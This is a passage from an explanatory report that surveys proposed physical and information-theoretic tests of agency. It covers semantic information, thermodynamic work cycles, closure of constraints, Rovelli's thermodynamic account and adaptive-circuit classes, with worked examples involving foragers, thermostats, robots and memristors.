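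Scrambling all the information does not show which part of it mattered. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble it partially, by merging states of the environment so that the system cannot tell them apart. They look for the merger that preserves the least information while leaving viability unchanged. The amount that remains is the semantic information, and its share of the total is the *semantic efficiency*.

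Suppose an organism remembers whether food lies to its left or right, and whether the last flower it passed was red or blue. Both possibilities are equally likely in each case, so its memory holds 2 bits. It has time to try only one side, and it starves if the food is on the other.

| What the scrambling preserves | Bits preserved | Organisms that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Side and colour | 2 | 100% |
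| Side only | 1 | 100% |
| Colour only | 1 | 50% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |

The organism needs only one specific bit for full survival, so it has 1 bit of semantic information and an efficiency of one half.

The states that make no difference can also lie within a single variable. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations with log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about which one contains food. But the agent can eat food up to one location away, so it does not need to distinguish between the three middle locations. Merging them leaves 1.37 bits, for an efficiency of about 0.6.

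In both examples the system has the information from the start, which makes it *stored* semantic information. A bacterium that swims up a gradient keeps acquiring new information instead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the useful part of this *observed* semantic information, and calculate it from the *transfer entropy*. If *X* is the system's present state, *X*′ its next state and *Y* the environment's present state, the transfer entropy at each step is:

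transfer entropy = *I*(*X*′;*Y*|*X*)

Informational autonomy measures how much a system's own state improves a prediction of its next state based on the environment, while transfer entropy measures the improvement from adding the environment to a prediction based on the system. The investigator scrambles the information that transfer entropy measures by blurring the system's response to its environment at every step, while leaving the environment's response to the system unchanged.

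### What a bit is worth

Acquiring a bit of information generally takes at least *k*T ln 2 of work, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The same work could instead have lowered the system's entropy by one bit, so costs and benefits have the same unit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call their ratio the *thermodynamic multiplier*:

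multiplier = viability lost when all the information is scrambled / bits of information

A value above 1 means that the benefit of the information exceeds the minimum energy needed to acquire it. In their example, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places. A system without information about its location will miss it half the time, losing 500,000 joules on average. At room temperature, that is enough energy to acquire more than 10²⁶ bits.

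For the organism with two memories, suppose starvation adds 20 bits of entropy. Scrambling both memories starves half the organisms, which adds 10 bits on average, plus 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the organism is alive. The multiplier is 11/2, or 5.5. If the organism did not remember the colour, the multiplier would be 11.

The food-seeking agent in the row of five locations loses 22.1 bits of viability when its information is scrambled, and has a multiplier of 9.5. Both figures depend heavily on the model's assumption that the dead state has an entropy of 100 bits. With 1,000 bits, both would be roughly ten times as large, although the amount of semantic information would still be 1.37 bits. Real organisms probably have far more viability to lose. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements of the atoms in *E. coli* is a living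 bacterium. They also caution that a system may use much more energy than the minimum to acquire its information, and that their comparison ignores any energy that the scrambling adds or removes.

### Agents as systems with much semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the higher a physical system scores for semantic information, the more of an autonomous agent it is. They leave open whether the score should be the amount, the value or the multiplier, and these can give very different results. In a variant of their model, the agent knows where the food is and moves away from it. It has 1.37 bits of semantic information, because scrambling them changes how likely it is to survive. But their value is −13.7 bits, because the agent would do better without them.

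Kolchinsky and Wolpert welcome negative values because philosophers have long wanted a theory of meaning to allow for information that misleads. But negative values are awkward in a measure of agency. The homing torpedo from the 1943 essay uses its information to blow itself up, so it ranks below a rock by the value of its information, though it may rank high by the amount of semantic information it has.

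### Foragers with faulty sensors

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried the idea on a simulated forager in a square field. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when its tank is empty. It travels in a straight line until it senses an item of food, then turns towards the item and eats it once it is within reach. It can sense food four times as far away as it can reach. The field is 100 times as wide as the forager's reach and starts with 1,000 food items, each worth a tenth of a tank. The items decay and reappear at random.

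Sowinski and colleagues measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime. They intervened by adding noise to its sense of direction. At noise level η, which runs from 0 to 1, the forager sets off at a random angle of up to η × 180 degrees to either side of the food. Each detection then gives it log₂(1/η) bits. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

| Largest error in direction | Bits per detection | Effect |
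|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0 | The sensor is useless |
| 45° | 2 | The forager sometimes misses |
| 14.5° | 3.6 | The forager only just never misses |
| 1.4° | 7 | The forager never misses, and barely has to detour |

As the noise increased, lifetime hardly changed until the error reached a threshold, then fell steeply. Below that threshold, runs averaged about 750 time steps, 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. According to the paper's formula, a forager with a useless sensor would last only 0.83 times as long as a full tank at the speed used for its main result.

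The threshold comes from geometry. If *r* is the forager's reach and *R* its sensing range, the critical noise level is:

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(*r*/*R*)

With *r*/*R* = 1/4, this gives the 14.5 degrees and 3.6 bits in the table. A forager that could reach half as far as it could sense would need only 2.6 bits. The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or had it search by wandering at random. They suggest that such thresholds might help explain how agents arise. But almost any machine that homes in on a target will have such a threshold, so finding one is weak evidence of agency.

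The curve is not quite flat before the threshold, because even a small error makes the forager travel slightly further. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition requires viability to be exactly unchanged, so every bit counts as necessary, and a perfect sense of direction supplies infinitely many bits. To get a finite answer, the researcher has to decide how small a loss of viability to ignore.

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, chose to ignore losses of up to 10%. They simulated a bacterium on a 10-by-10 grid with a moving source of food. The bacterium counts the food particles on its own square and the eight around it, up to nine. It keeps going straight unless the count falls or is zero, in which case it moves in a random direction. It loses 5% of its full weight at every step and regains 20% when it lands on food.

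The main intervention capped the number of particles the bacterium could count. After 200 steps, a cap of three was enough for nearly full survival if the source released one particle per step, but with two or three particles per step the bacterium needed a cap of four. Where food is plentiful, the count often reaches a low cap, so the bacterium cannot tell whether there is more food ahead. Survival rose roughly in proportion to the transfer entropy when food was scarce, but levelled off when food was more plentiful. The same bacterium can therefore have more or less semantic information depending on its food supply.

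### From models to organisms

Brand and colleagues describe their result as the first measurement of how much information such a bacterium uses to survive, but their bacterium is a computer simulation. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) review this research in *The Physics of Life*, and the applications of semantic information they describe are also models. They propose experiments, for example with self-copying molecules in a reactor under changing light. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a more recent talk by Maurizio Magarini, one of Brand's co-authors, who again drew on models of synthetic cells and on bacteria swimming towards food.

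Some applications change the theory to make it usable. Synthetic cells are not yet alive, so *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* replaces survival with the completion of a set task, such as releasing a toxin that kills cancer cells. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) replaces it with the effectiveness of a drug. These quantities may be useful to engineers, but they depend on externally chosen goals, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to avoid.

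Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, studied a model planet whose black and white daisies regulate its temperature. They left out the scrambling because trying every possible intervention is infeasible for all but the smallest systems. They therefore measured only correlation, which cannot separate the food bit from the colour bit. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) uses scrambling but doesn't consider viability. It compares the system's whole trajectory with and without the scrambling. By this measure, the colour of the flower would count if it made the organism turn its head.

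### Is low entropy the same as staying alive?

Almost none of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms produce a living bacterium, so a bacterium with high entropy is almost certainly dead. Low entropy does not mean it is alive, however, because a system can have low entropy and still be in the wrong states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede this, and add that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so entropy is a poor measure of whether a system has kept its identity.

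Preserved corpses are a harder problem. Suppose a fly's eyesight keeps it from landing in sticky resin. If someone scrambles what the fly sees, it is more likely to get stuck, and the resin may preserve its body for a very long time. A year later, the flies that avoided the resin have died and rotted, so their eyesight counts as harmful when measured by entropy.

One alternative is to define viability as the probability that the system is in one of its living states, but this requires a list of those states, which nobody can produce for *E. coli*. Another is to use the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, but the usual formula does not work for many systems with energy flowing through them. Simulations avoid the problem because the programmer specifies what counts as death, such as an empty fuel tank.

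Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, say that viability comes from a system's own dynamics and is not imposed from outside. In the 2018 paper, however, the scientist chooses the viability function, although it may be possible in principle to derive one from the dynamics. An imposed measure of survival would be open to much the same objection as an imposed goal.

The amount of semantic information also depends on the timescale. A bird's memory of where it hid food has little effect on whether it is alive a minute later, but a large effect on whether it survives the winter. The memory makes no difference after a century, because the bird would be dead either way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the system, timescale and starting probabilities that give the most semantic information, which might allow a computer to find agents automatically.

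This would replace several arbitrary choices with one rule, but it would require a very large search. The daisy model's four variables can be divided into agent and environment in 14 ways, and 20 variables could be divided in over a million. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues needed about 8,000 core-hours for one set of parameters, with the division already fixed. The rule also leaves open whether to maximise the amount of semantic information or its value, and the two may pick out different systems.

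### The thermostat and the robot that needs its charger

Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish the rock from the bacterium, whereas the causal test gave a single bacterium the same result as a stone. They do not discuss thermostats, but their method can be applied to one. If a thermostat receives random temperature readings, the room becomes uncomfortable, but the thermostat lasts just as long. Its information does not help it persist, so it has no semantic information.

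This conclusion depends on leaving the owner out of the environment. An owner would soon replace a thermostat that heated at random, so over a year an accurate sensor helps the thermostat keep existing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an artificial pancreas that measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. They treat the patient as the system and the device as part of the environment, so the information counts because it keeps the patient alive.

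Machines that have to keep themselves running score higher on this measure. Consider a robot whose charger is in one of four rooms and whose battery has enough power left to visit only one. Remembering the right room takes 2 bits, and if someone scrambles this memory, the robot has a three in four chance of running out of power. If viability is defined as the probability that the robot is still running, both bits are semantic and its efficiency is 1. This example is not from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, but it is consistent with their view that robots can in principle be autonomous agents. Their definition deliberately ignores a system's history, so it doesn't matter that an engineer designed the robot to look for its charger. If the robot also cleans floors, its memory of where the dirt is does not count as semantic information, even though its owner bought it to clean.

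However, the robot's advantage over the thermostat largely disappears when viability is measured by negative entropy. A robot with a flat battery stops moving but stays orderly, and it rusts no faster than one that is running. A starved bacterium, by contrast, falls apart because it has to keep rebuilding its own parts.

A program that follows fixed rules can still have semantic information. Sowinski and colleagues' basic forager is a completely deterministic automaton, yet it survives much longer when its sensor works. By the same reasoning, the maze robot has no semantic information if it runs on mains power, but it has some if it needs to follow the wall to reach a charger before its battery dies. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (Naidoo, 2023) proposes using semantic information to rank AI systems as agents. How long such a system keeps running depends mainly on the people who operate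 it, so its rank would depend heavily on whether they are counted as part of its environment.

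## Work cycles and self-produced constraints

Semantic information measures the information a system needs to survive. Other theories of agency start from the fact that living things keep rebuilding their own parts. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed an influential one.

In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) asks what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, as a bacterium seems to do when it swims towards glucose. He defines an autonomous agent as a system that reproduces itself and performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle. He holds that this definition can be judged by its usefulness but not by its truth. On the website Edge, he wrote that he was not sure of his answer.

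### Work needs constraints

The textbook example of a work cycle is the Carnot engine, an idealised machine in which a gas pushes a piston. The engine needs a hot body and a cold one, and it goes through four steps:

1. The cylinder touches the hot body. The gas expands, pushes the piston out and draws in heat.
2. The cylinder moves away from both bodies. The gas keeps expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
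3. The cylinder touches the cold body, and something pushes the piston back in. The gas gives off heat as it shrinks.
4. The cylinder moves away again, and further pushing heats the gas to its starting temperature.

The gas expands by itself, but something has to push it back. Compressing the gas takes less work than its expansion produced because it is now colder, so each cycle produces more work than it uses. If the two bodies are at 400 and 300 kelvin, up to a quarter of the heat drawn in can become work.

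A work cycle therefore links a process that happens by itself to one that has to be driven. Kauffman draws the engine with a handle because someone has to move the cylinder at the right moments, which gears do in a real engine. He argues that science has theories of matter, energy, entropy and information, but no theory of the kind of organisation that the handle provides.

He also adopts the chemist Peter Atkins's definition of work as the constrained release of energy into a few degrees of freedom, meaning a few of the many ways things can move. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) illustrates this with a cannon. Gunpowder that explodes in the open scatters its energy in all directions, but in a barrel it drives the ball one way. Somebody had to do work to make the barrel. So work needs constraints, and making constraints usually takes work. However, some constraints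 form without it as a system settles into a state of lower energy, which is how fatty molecules called lipids assemble into a membrane.

### A molecular agent

Kauffman's example of a minimal agent is a hypothetical mixture of molecules. It contains a DNA strand six bases long, which lines up two matching strands of three bases each and joins them. The new strand has the same sequence as the first, so the first has copied itself. Von Kiedrowski achieved this step in the laboratory in 1986. Kauffman, in *Autonomous Agents*, a report to NASA, says that such a system is not yet an agent, because the copying only runs downhill in energy. He therefore adds an engine with two strokes:

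1. Pyrophosphate, a molecule that consists of two linked phosphates, splits in two. The energy from this drives the copying beyond the point where it would otherwise stop.
2. Light lifts an electron to a higher energy. When the electron falls back, the energy it gives up links the phosphates again, with one of the short strands as the catalyst.

Two chemical signals replace the handle. Free phosphate speeds up the copying, and pyrophosphate slows its own production. Copying therefore happens in a burst once enough phosphate has built up, and recharging follows once pyrophosphate has run low.

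Kauffman and his collaborators simulated the mixture using equations with thirteen adjustable parameters. In the simulation, the mixture reproduced better than the DNA did without the engine, so Kauffman concludes that natural selection would favour it. In 2003 he wrote that researchers had made self-copying molecules and molecular motors but had not yet combined them in one system.

The mixture in this example meets the definition even though it does nothing to find the short strands and light it uses. People say that a bacterium acts on its own behalf because it swims, but the definition counts the spinning of its flagellum only as a work cycle, wherever the bacterium is heading. Kauffman concedes that he jumps from facts to values by definition. He suspects that he has found the minimum physical conditions under which it is natural to talk about doings as well as happenings.

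### A mule, an engine and a flame

Kauffman says that all free-living organisms meet his definition. A mule is a counterexample, because its heart and muscles perform work cycles but it is sterile. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, he allows for "weird special cases" among cells, but infertility is too common among animals to count as a special case. The definition also implies that a cat stops being an agent when it is neutered. The mule's cells do reproduce, but that would make only the cells agents.

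A heat engine performs work cycles but cannot reproduce, so it is not an agent either. A flame is a less clear case, but it also fails, because it has no work cycle. One candle can light another, which is reproduction of a sort, but burning wax only loses free energy, like the DNA without its engine, and nothing recharges it for another cycle.

These results follow from the definition, and the mule is a serious problem for it. Kauffman could drop the reproduction requirement, but then every car engine would qualify. He also doesn't explain why reproduction and a work cycle together amount to acting on one's own behalf. A better candidate appears later in the same article. Unlike an engine, which does not build its own cylinder, a cell does work to build constraints. These constraints channel energy into more work, which builds more constraints, until the cell has made a rough copy of itself.

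### Constraints that maintain each other

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, develop this idea without requiring reproduction. They call a structure *C* a constraint on a process *A* → *B*, at a given timescale, if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently under the influence of *C* than without it.
2. The aspects of *C* that make this difference stay the same while the process runs.

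Blood vessels, for example, carry oxygen close to every cell. Diffusion alone would not distribute it this way, and delivering the oxygen does not change the vessels' shape. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and is back in its original state when the reaction ends, but it changes briefly when it binds to the molecules it works on, and it decays over longer periods. So a structure is a constraint only relative to a particular process and timescale.

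One constraint depends on another if the other channels the process that makes or repairs it. A cell contains many such dependences:

| Constraint | What it channels | What renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | Chemical reactions, including those that make lipids | Ribosomes, which build proteins by following messenger RNA |
| Membrane | The movement of molecules into and out of the cell | Enzymes, which make its lipids |
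| Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into proteins | Enzymes and older ribosomes, working with materials that the membrane keeps inside |

A set of constraints has *closure* if each member depends directly on another, each helps to produce or maintain another, and the set does not split into two separate closed sets. Energy and matter still flow through a system with closure, and *Biological Autonomy*, a 2015 book by Moreno and Mossio, distinguishes this open regime of processes from the closed regime of dependence between constraints. A glass dish constrains the bacteria that grow in it, but it is not part of the closed set because the bacteria do not maintain the glass.

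A mule has closure because its organs maintain each other, whether or not it has foals. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, also use closure to explain what it means for an organism to have a goal. The effects of an organism's activity help keep it in existence, so they identify its goal with its own conditions of existence.

### Flames and hurricanes

A flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the heat turns it into vapour, which burns. But the flame does not make or repair the wick, and gradually destroys it. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) says that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle have closure of processes, but not necessarily closure of constraints. Montévil and Mossio exclude the water cycle because sea, cloud, rain and rivers turn into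 each other without constraining each other. The constraints, such as the shape of the ground, come from outside the cycle. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) likewise describes closure as the step from a flame to a cell.

A hurricane is a harder case. Meteorologists model it as a heat engine that takes up heat from the sea and releases it high in the atmosphere. The spiral of wind channels incoming air and keeps its shape as air passes through it, and this flow keeps the spiral going. The spiral could therefore count as a constraint that maintains itself. Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about whether such structures constrain themselves, and leave the question open. Even if they do, closure requires at least two constraints that maintain each other. But one could describe the ring of cloud around the eye and the inflow near the sea as two constraints, so whether a hurricane meets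 this requirement depends partly on how one divides up the storm.

Kauffman's criterion and closure agree about most of these systems, but not about the mule:

| System | Reproduces | Performs a work cycle | Has closure of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Virus outside a host | No | No | No |
| Heat engine | No | Yes | No |
| Candle flame | In a sense | No | No |
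| Hurricane | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Thermostat | No | No | No |

Closure deals with the mule better, but it may be too easy to achieve in a test tube. Two kinds of molecule that each speed up the formation of the other seem to satisfy Montévil and Mossio's definition, even without a membrane or behaviour. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether complex chemical systems have closure, but *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* says that all collectively autocatalytic systems (sets of molecules that catalyse each other's formation) have it. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* concludes that systems with constraint closure are molecular autonomous agents because they perform work cycles. That standard is much looser than the one in Kauffman's report to NASA, where DNA that copied itself did not count as an agent until he had added an engine.

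### Can closure be measured?

Closure is in principle a yes-or-no property of a network of dependences, but Montévil and Mossio say that nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism. They recommend ascribing closure to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the best description available. A new discovery can change which set that is, so ascribing closure is more like making a provisional judgment than taking a measurement.

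In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to make the diagnosis testable. The investigator states which behaviour, boundary and timescale the claim of closure covers, separates the slow structures from the fast processes they channel, and draws a graph of what produces or repairs what. The investigator then disrupts one constraint at a time to see whether the behaviour changes as the graph predicts and whether the system restores what it has lost. A cell that loses some of its enzymes makes new ones, for example, whereas a thermostat can't repair a cut wire. The investigator then repeats the analysis with other boundaries and timescales.

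The results can be graded. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest rating the evidence for each constraint from 0 to 1 and reporting the whole list of ratings. The ratings measure how strong the evidence for closure is, not how much closure the system has.

They also think that closure alone does not make an agent, and distinguish four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short of it |
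|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue | A pattern, such as a flame, that does not maintain its own constraints |
| Goal-directedness | Steers itself towards states that keep it viable | Settling into equilibrium, or pursuing a goal set from outside |
| Agency | Uses internal structures that it maintains itself to act in anticipation of possible futures | Fixed feedback on variables that someone else chose |
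| Open-endedness | Changes which variables, actions and norms matter to it | Adjusting numbers within a fixed range of possibilities |

Each condition builds on the one above it, but López-Díaz and Gershenson describe a partial order, not a sequence of evolutionary stages. Some systems don't fit a single sequence. A virus can evolve without being autonomous, and a machine can pursue goals that someone else gave it. They criticise Barandiaran and colleagues' account as too permissive because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all show stable behaviour. This criticism is unfair, since the account already requires a norm that comes from the system itself.

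### Six metrics without data

Late in the paper, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose six metrics. They insist that none is enough by itself, since each can be high for the wrong reason:

| Metric | What it would measure | Why a high score is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic closure index | The share of a system's "interpreters", the parts that connect signals to effects, that it maintains itself | The system may not anticipate anything |
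| Measurement–control complementarity | How well sensing predicts later action, and action later sensing | Engineered control systems can also score highly |
| Anticipatory modulation index | How much internal states that represent possible futures improve predictions of its actions | Someone else may have supplied its interpreters |
| Affordance reconstruction rate | How often it gains new and useful ways to sense and act | It may simply be unstable |
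| Syntactic open-endedness | Whether it keeps producing novelty beyond what a fixed description could generate | Novelty is not agency |
| Viability-corrected skill acquisition | How much skill it gains for a given cost while staying viable | Someone else may have set the tasks |

On their account, agency requires evidence from the first three together. The semantic closure index is the easiest to calculate:

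index = Σ *W*(*i*) · internal(*i*) · functional(*i*) / Σ *W*(*i*)

Here *W*(*i*) is how much interpreter *i* matters for viability. Of the other two terms, one is 1 if processes inside the system maintain the interpreter, the other is 1 if disturbing it disrupts the link between sensing and action, and each is otherwise 0. Suppose a cell has three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an experimenter keeps supplying the third. Only the first two count toward the index, which is (5 + 3)/10, or 0.8.

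The formula does not account for what maintains the parts that maintain the interpreters. Suppose a robot carries a printer that replaces its sensors and switches when they wear out. If the sensors and switches are its only interpreters, the robot scores 1, even though the printer came from a factory and nothing inside the robot can repair it. The graph of dependences would show this, so the index cannot replace the longer procedure.

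The anticipatory index shares a problem with informational autonomy. It measures how much internal states improve a prediction that already uses the system's history. If the system is deterministic and the history is long enough, they add nothing, however much the system anticipates. López-Díaz and Gershenson's alternative version avoids this by leaving out the history. It measures how much internal states help to predict future viability, and how much disrupting those states reduces the system's ability to protect that viability. This reduction is the more convincing evidence, because a state that merely accompanies good decisions would also improve predictions.

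They list four findings that would count against the theory:

- Systems that it classifies as strongly agentive only adjust numbers within a fixed network of sensing and action.
- Disrupting the supposed anticipatory structures has no specific effect on adaptive action.
- The system does not produce or maintain its own interpreters.
- New ways of sensing and acting do not preserve viability.

The third and fourth would show only that a particular system lacks closure or open-endedness. The first and second come closer to testing the theory, especially if they held for bacteria and animals. Even then, a defender could say that those organisms are not agents in the required sense. Kauffman says that his own definition could turn out to be useless without being false.

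The paper does not calculate any of the metrics from data. Its "Proof of Concept" section discusses artificial vesicles that reproduce, slime moulds, small robots built from living cells, groups of cells and nervous systems, but gives only the results the theory predicts. The vesicles, for example, should have a low semantic closure index and weak anticipation. For the slime mould *Physarum*, the paper suggests disrupting its internal calcium rhythms while leaving the chemical gradients around it in place, to see whether its adaptive behaviour suffers. According to the paper, another 2026 paper has developed and tested syntactic open-endedness, but this metric is not by itself a measure of agency.

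### Turning low entropy into information

The physicist Carlo Rovelli gives a very different account, which requires neither reproduction nor closure. *Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) starts with the fact that a gas heats up when compressed. The gas behaves the same way whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives the air down a mountainside. The person or the wind can count as the agent if we are interested only in the gas and ignore what caused the push. For Rovelli, calling something an agent always means leaving some physical links out of the description.

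A choice between *N* equally likely alternatives produces log₂ *N* bits of information, and Rovelli asks where these bits come from. In his model, a hot system (the agent) occasionally touches one of *N* cold systems (the world) and passes it a little heat *Q*. For a while, that system is warmer than the rest, so an observer can see which of the *N* possibilities has happened. The transfer is irreversible, and Rovelli requires the information to be less than the entropy it produces. With the physical constants written out, the condition is:

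*k* ln 2 · log₂ *N* < *Q*/*T*(world) − *Q*/*T*(agent)

Suppose the agent is at 310 kelvin and the world at 300. Choosing among eight alternatives produces 3 bits, so the agent has to pass more than 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat to the world. If both are at the same temperature, the right-hand side is zero and no choice is possible. In this sense, agency turns low entropy into information. Rovelli compares agency, in which a system leaves a trace on the world, to memory, in which the world leaves a trace on a system. In the model, agents affect the future and not the past because heat flows from hot to cold in only one direction of time.

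Rovelli's model would be far too permissive as a test of agency, because a hot stone that rolls against one of eight cold stones meets its conditions. Rovelli calls the ingredients meagre, and he aims to explain how choosing fits with physics, not to distinguish agents from other things. Like Kauffman, he finds that agency requires a system out of equilibrium, but nearly everything else that happens requires one too.

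He distinguishes several kinds of agent and puts computers in their own category. An *internal agent* has complex internal workings that we could reconstruct, such as a computer that controls a door or one that plays chess. The chess program's rules fully account for its move, so the choice produces no entropy. An *independent agent*, such as a person, has internal workings too complex for us to reconstruct.

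This leaves the status of many machines undecided. Rovelli doesn't say who "we" are, and the programmer may be able to reconstruct a move that others can't. If the chess program chose its opening by amplifying thermal noise in a circuit, the choice would be unpredictable and irreversible, produce information, and affect the future. It would have all four features Rovelli lists for independent agency, but the program would have no more of a stake in the game than before.

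*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, January 2026) relates thermodynamics to goals more directly. It measures intelligence as the goal-directed work a system brings about per nat of information it processes irreversibly (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Fagan subtracts what would have happened if the system had been passive, so changes already under way don't count. But the investigator has to specify the goal before calculating the score. If the goal is a warm house, a thermostat could score extremely highly, because a single switch can set off a lot of heating. The measure can therefore compare how efficiently systems serve a given goal, but it doesn't test whether the goal is their own.

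### A thermostat, a program and a factory

Kauffman's definition excludes the thermostat because it cannot reproduce, though this is the report's own inference. Closure also excludes it, a conclusion close to what the sources say. Montévil and Mossio mention the thermostat as the classic example of an artefact that keeps a variable steady, to show that steadiness alone does not capture what is special about organisms. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that its function comes from a designer or user. The sensor and the switch constrain the heating, but a factory made them both, and neither repairs the other. A thermostat that keeps a house above freezing may protect its own casing from frost, but it does not make or repair the casing.

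The same result can be derived for the maze robot. Its program counts as a constraint on its motors because it steers the robot without being changed, but nothing the robot does renews the program, the memory chip or the wheels. Finding a charger would not change this, because electricity powers the robot but does not replace its worn parts. A program that copies itself from one computer to another is more like a virus, since it reproduces only with machinery that something else built and maintains.

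Machines could still qualify as agents in principle. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a non-living system could count as an agent if it had closure, norms and anticipation comparable to those of living systems. An automated factory that made and repaired all its own machines, including the ones that did the repairs, would have closure. Mossio and Bich expect anything complex enough for this to be biological or at the edge of biology, so they might call the factory a strange kind of organism. The factory's control program could still be as fixed as the maze robot's, as long as the factory kept replacing the chips that stored it.

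## Do the system's rules change, and can its behaviour be predicted?

Many people would still call the self-repairing factory a mere mechanism if its control program never changed, or if someone could predict everything it did. Some researchers have tried to turn these objections into tests of whether a system's rules change or whether its behaviour can be predicted.

### Three classes of system

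In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems by how they turn an input *I* into a response *R*. They distrust behaviour alone as evidence of agency because circumstances can hide what a system is able to do, as when the best poker player at the table loses with bad cards.

A Class I system only scales its input and adds some random noise ε:

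*R*(*t*) = α(*t*) · *I*(*t*) + ε(*t*)

The factor α may drift over time, but not because of the input. Anyone who knows α can therefore work back from the response to the input, apart from the noise. Ordinary resistors and simple reflexes are in this category.

A Class II system applies a fixed transformation *T*, which can draw on a memory of earlier inputs and can discard information:

*R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*)

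Kagan and colleagues' examples include electronic filters and possibly blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

In a Class III system, each response changes the transformation that the next input will meet, according to an adaptation rule *G*:

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + ε  and  *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

They place biological neural networks in Class III, along with recurrent neural networks, programs that feed their earlier activity back in as input. They claim that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but not that every Class III system is an agent.

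### Three simulated circuits

Kagan and colleagues simulated one example of each class. The first, a "thermostatic switch", multiplies its input by one of two numbers and alternates between them on a timer. The timer runs independently of the input, so unlike a thermostat, the system does not switch in response to temperature or anything else.

The second is an ideal memristor, a circuit component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. Its internal state η sets the resistance *M*, and the current *i* changes η:

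*M* = *M*(off) · (1 − η) + *M*(on) · η

*i* = *V*/*M*  and  dη/d*t* = (*M*(off)/β) · *i* − *a*η

Here *V* is the voltage, and β and *a* are constants. The last term makes the memory fade when no current flows.

The third circuit adds a mechanism that adjusts the signal *u* before it reaches the memristor:

*V* = *A* · *u* + *b*

d*A*/d*t* = γ₁ · (σ² − σ\*²)  and  d*b*/d*t* = γ₂ · (η\* − η̄)

The average state η̄ and the variability σ² summarise the memristor's recent activity. The amplitude *A* and the offset *b* change slowly, depending on how far these two values are from their targets, η\* and σ\*². The design imitates biological receptors, which change their sensitivity after prolonged stimulation.

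Kagan and colleagues tested each circuit for memory by feeding it a regular wave and plotting its response against the input. A circuit without memory gives the same response whenever the input has the same value, so its plot is a line. If the response also depends on what came before, the rising and falling halves of the wave trace different paths on the plot, forming a loop.

To look for adaptation, they used a wave that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. They fitted a straight line, response = *m* · input + *b*, to four-second stretches of the record, each starting one second after the last. The slope *m* is the gain, or how strongly the circuit responds to the input during that stretch.

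| Circuit | Response plotted against input | Gain over time | Delay between input and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed switch | Two fixed lines | Constant | None |
| Ideal memristor | A loop that repeats exactly | Settles to a constant | Small and constant |
| Adaptive memristor | A loop that gradually shifts | Rises clearly after about 30 seconds | Grows steadily |

The three circuits clearly behave differently, but a changing gain does not show that a rule has changed. The frequency rises during the test, and many circuits with fixed rules respond differently to fast and slow waves. Kagan and colleagues put the low-pass filter, which blocks fast waves, in Class II. With a cut-off of 1 cycle per second, its fitted gain would fall from about 1 at the start to a half at the cut-off and a hundredth at the end, even though its rule never changes.

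The shifting loop is better evidence, because the input's frequency does not change. But it shows only that something in the circuit is still changing, which could be a battery running down. An investigator would have to repeat the test with different inputs to find out whether the drift depends on them.

### Is it the rule that changes, or the state?

Kagan and colleagues write that in Class III "the transformation itself is a state variable". If so, we can describe the whole system, leaving out the noise, with one function *F*:

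(*R*ₜ, *T*ₜ₊₁) = *F*(*I*ₜ, *T*ₜ), where *F*(*I*, *T*) = (*T*[*I*], *G*(*T*, *T*[*I*]))

*F* never changes. Described this way, a Class III system is a Class II system with more memory.

The same is true of Kagan and colleagues' adaptive memristor. Its state consists of η, *A*, *b* and the running averages, all governed by fixed equations. They argue that the ideal memristor belongs in Class II because its resistance changes while the form and parameters of its law do not. But the adaptive memristor's equations also keep their form, and γ₁, γ₂ and the targets are constants.

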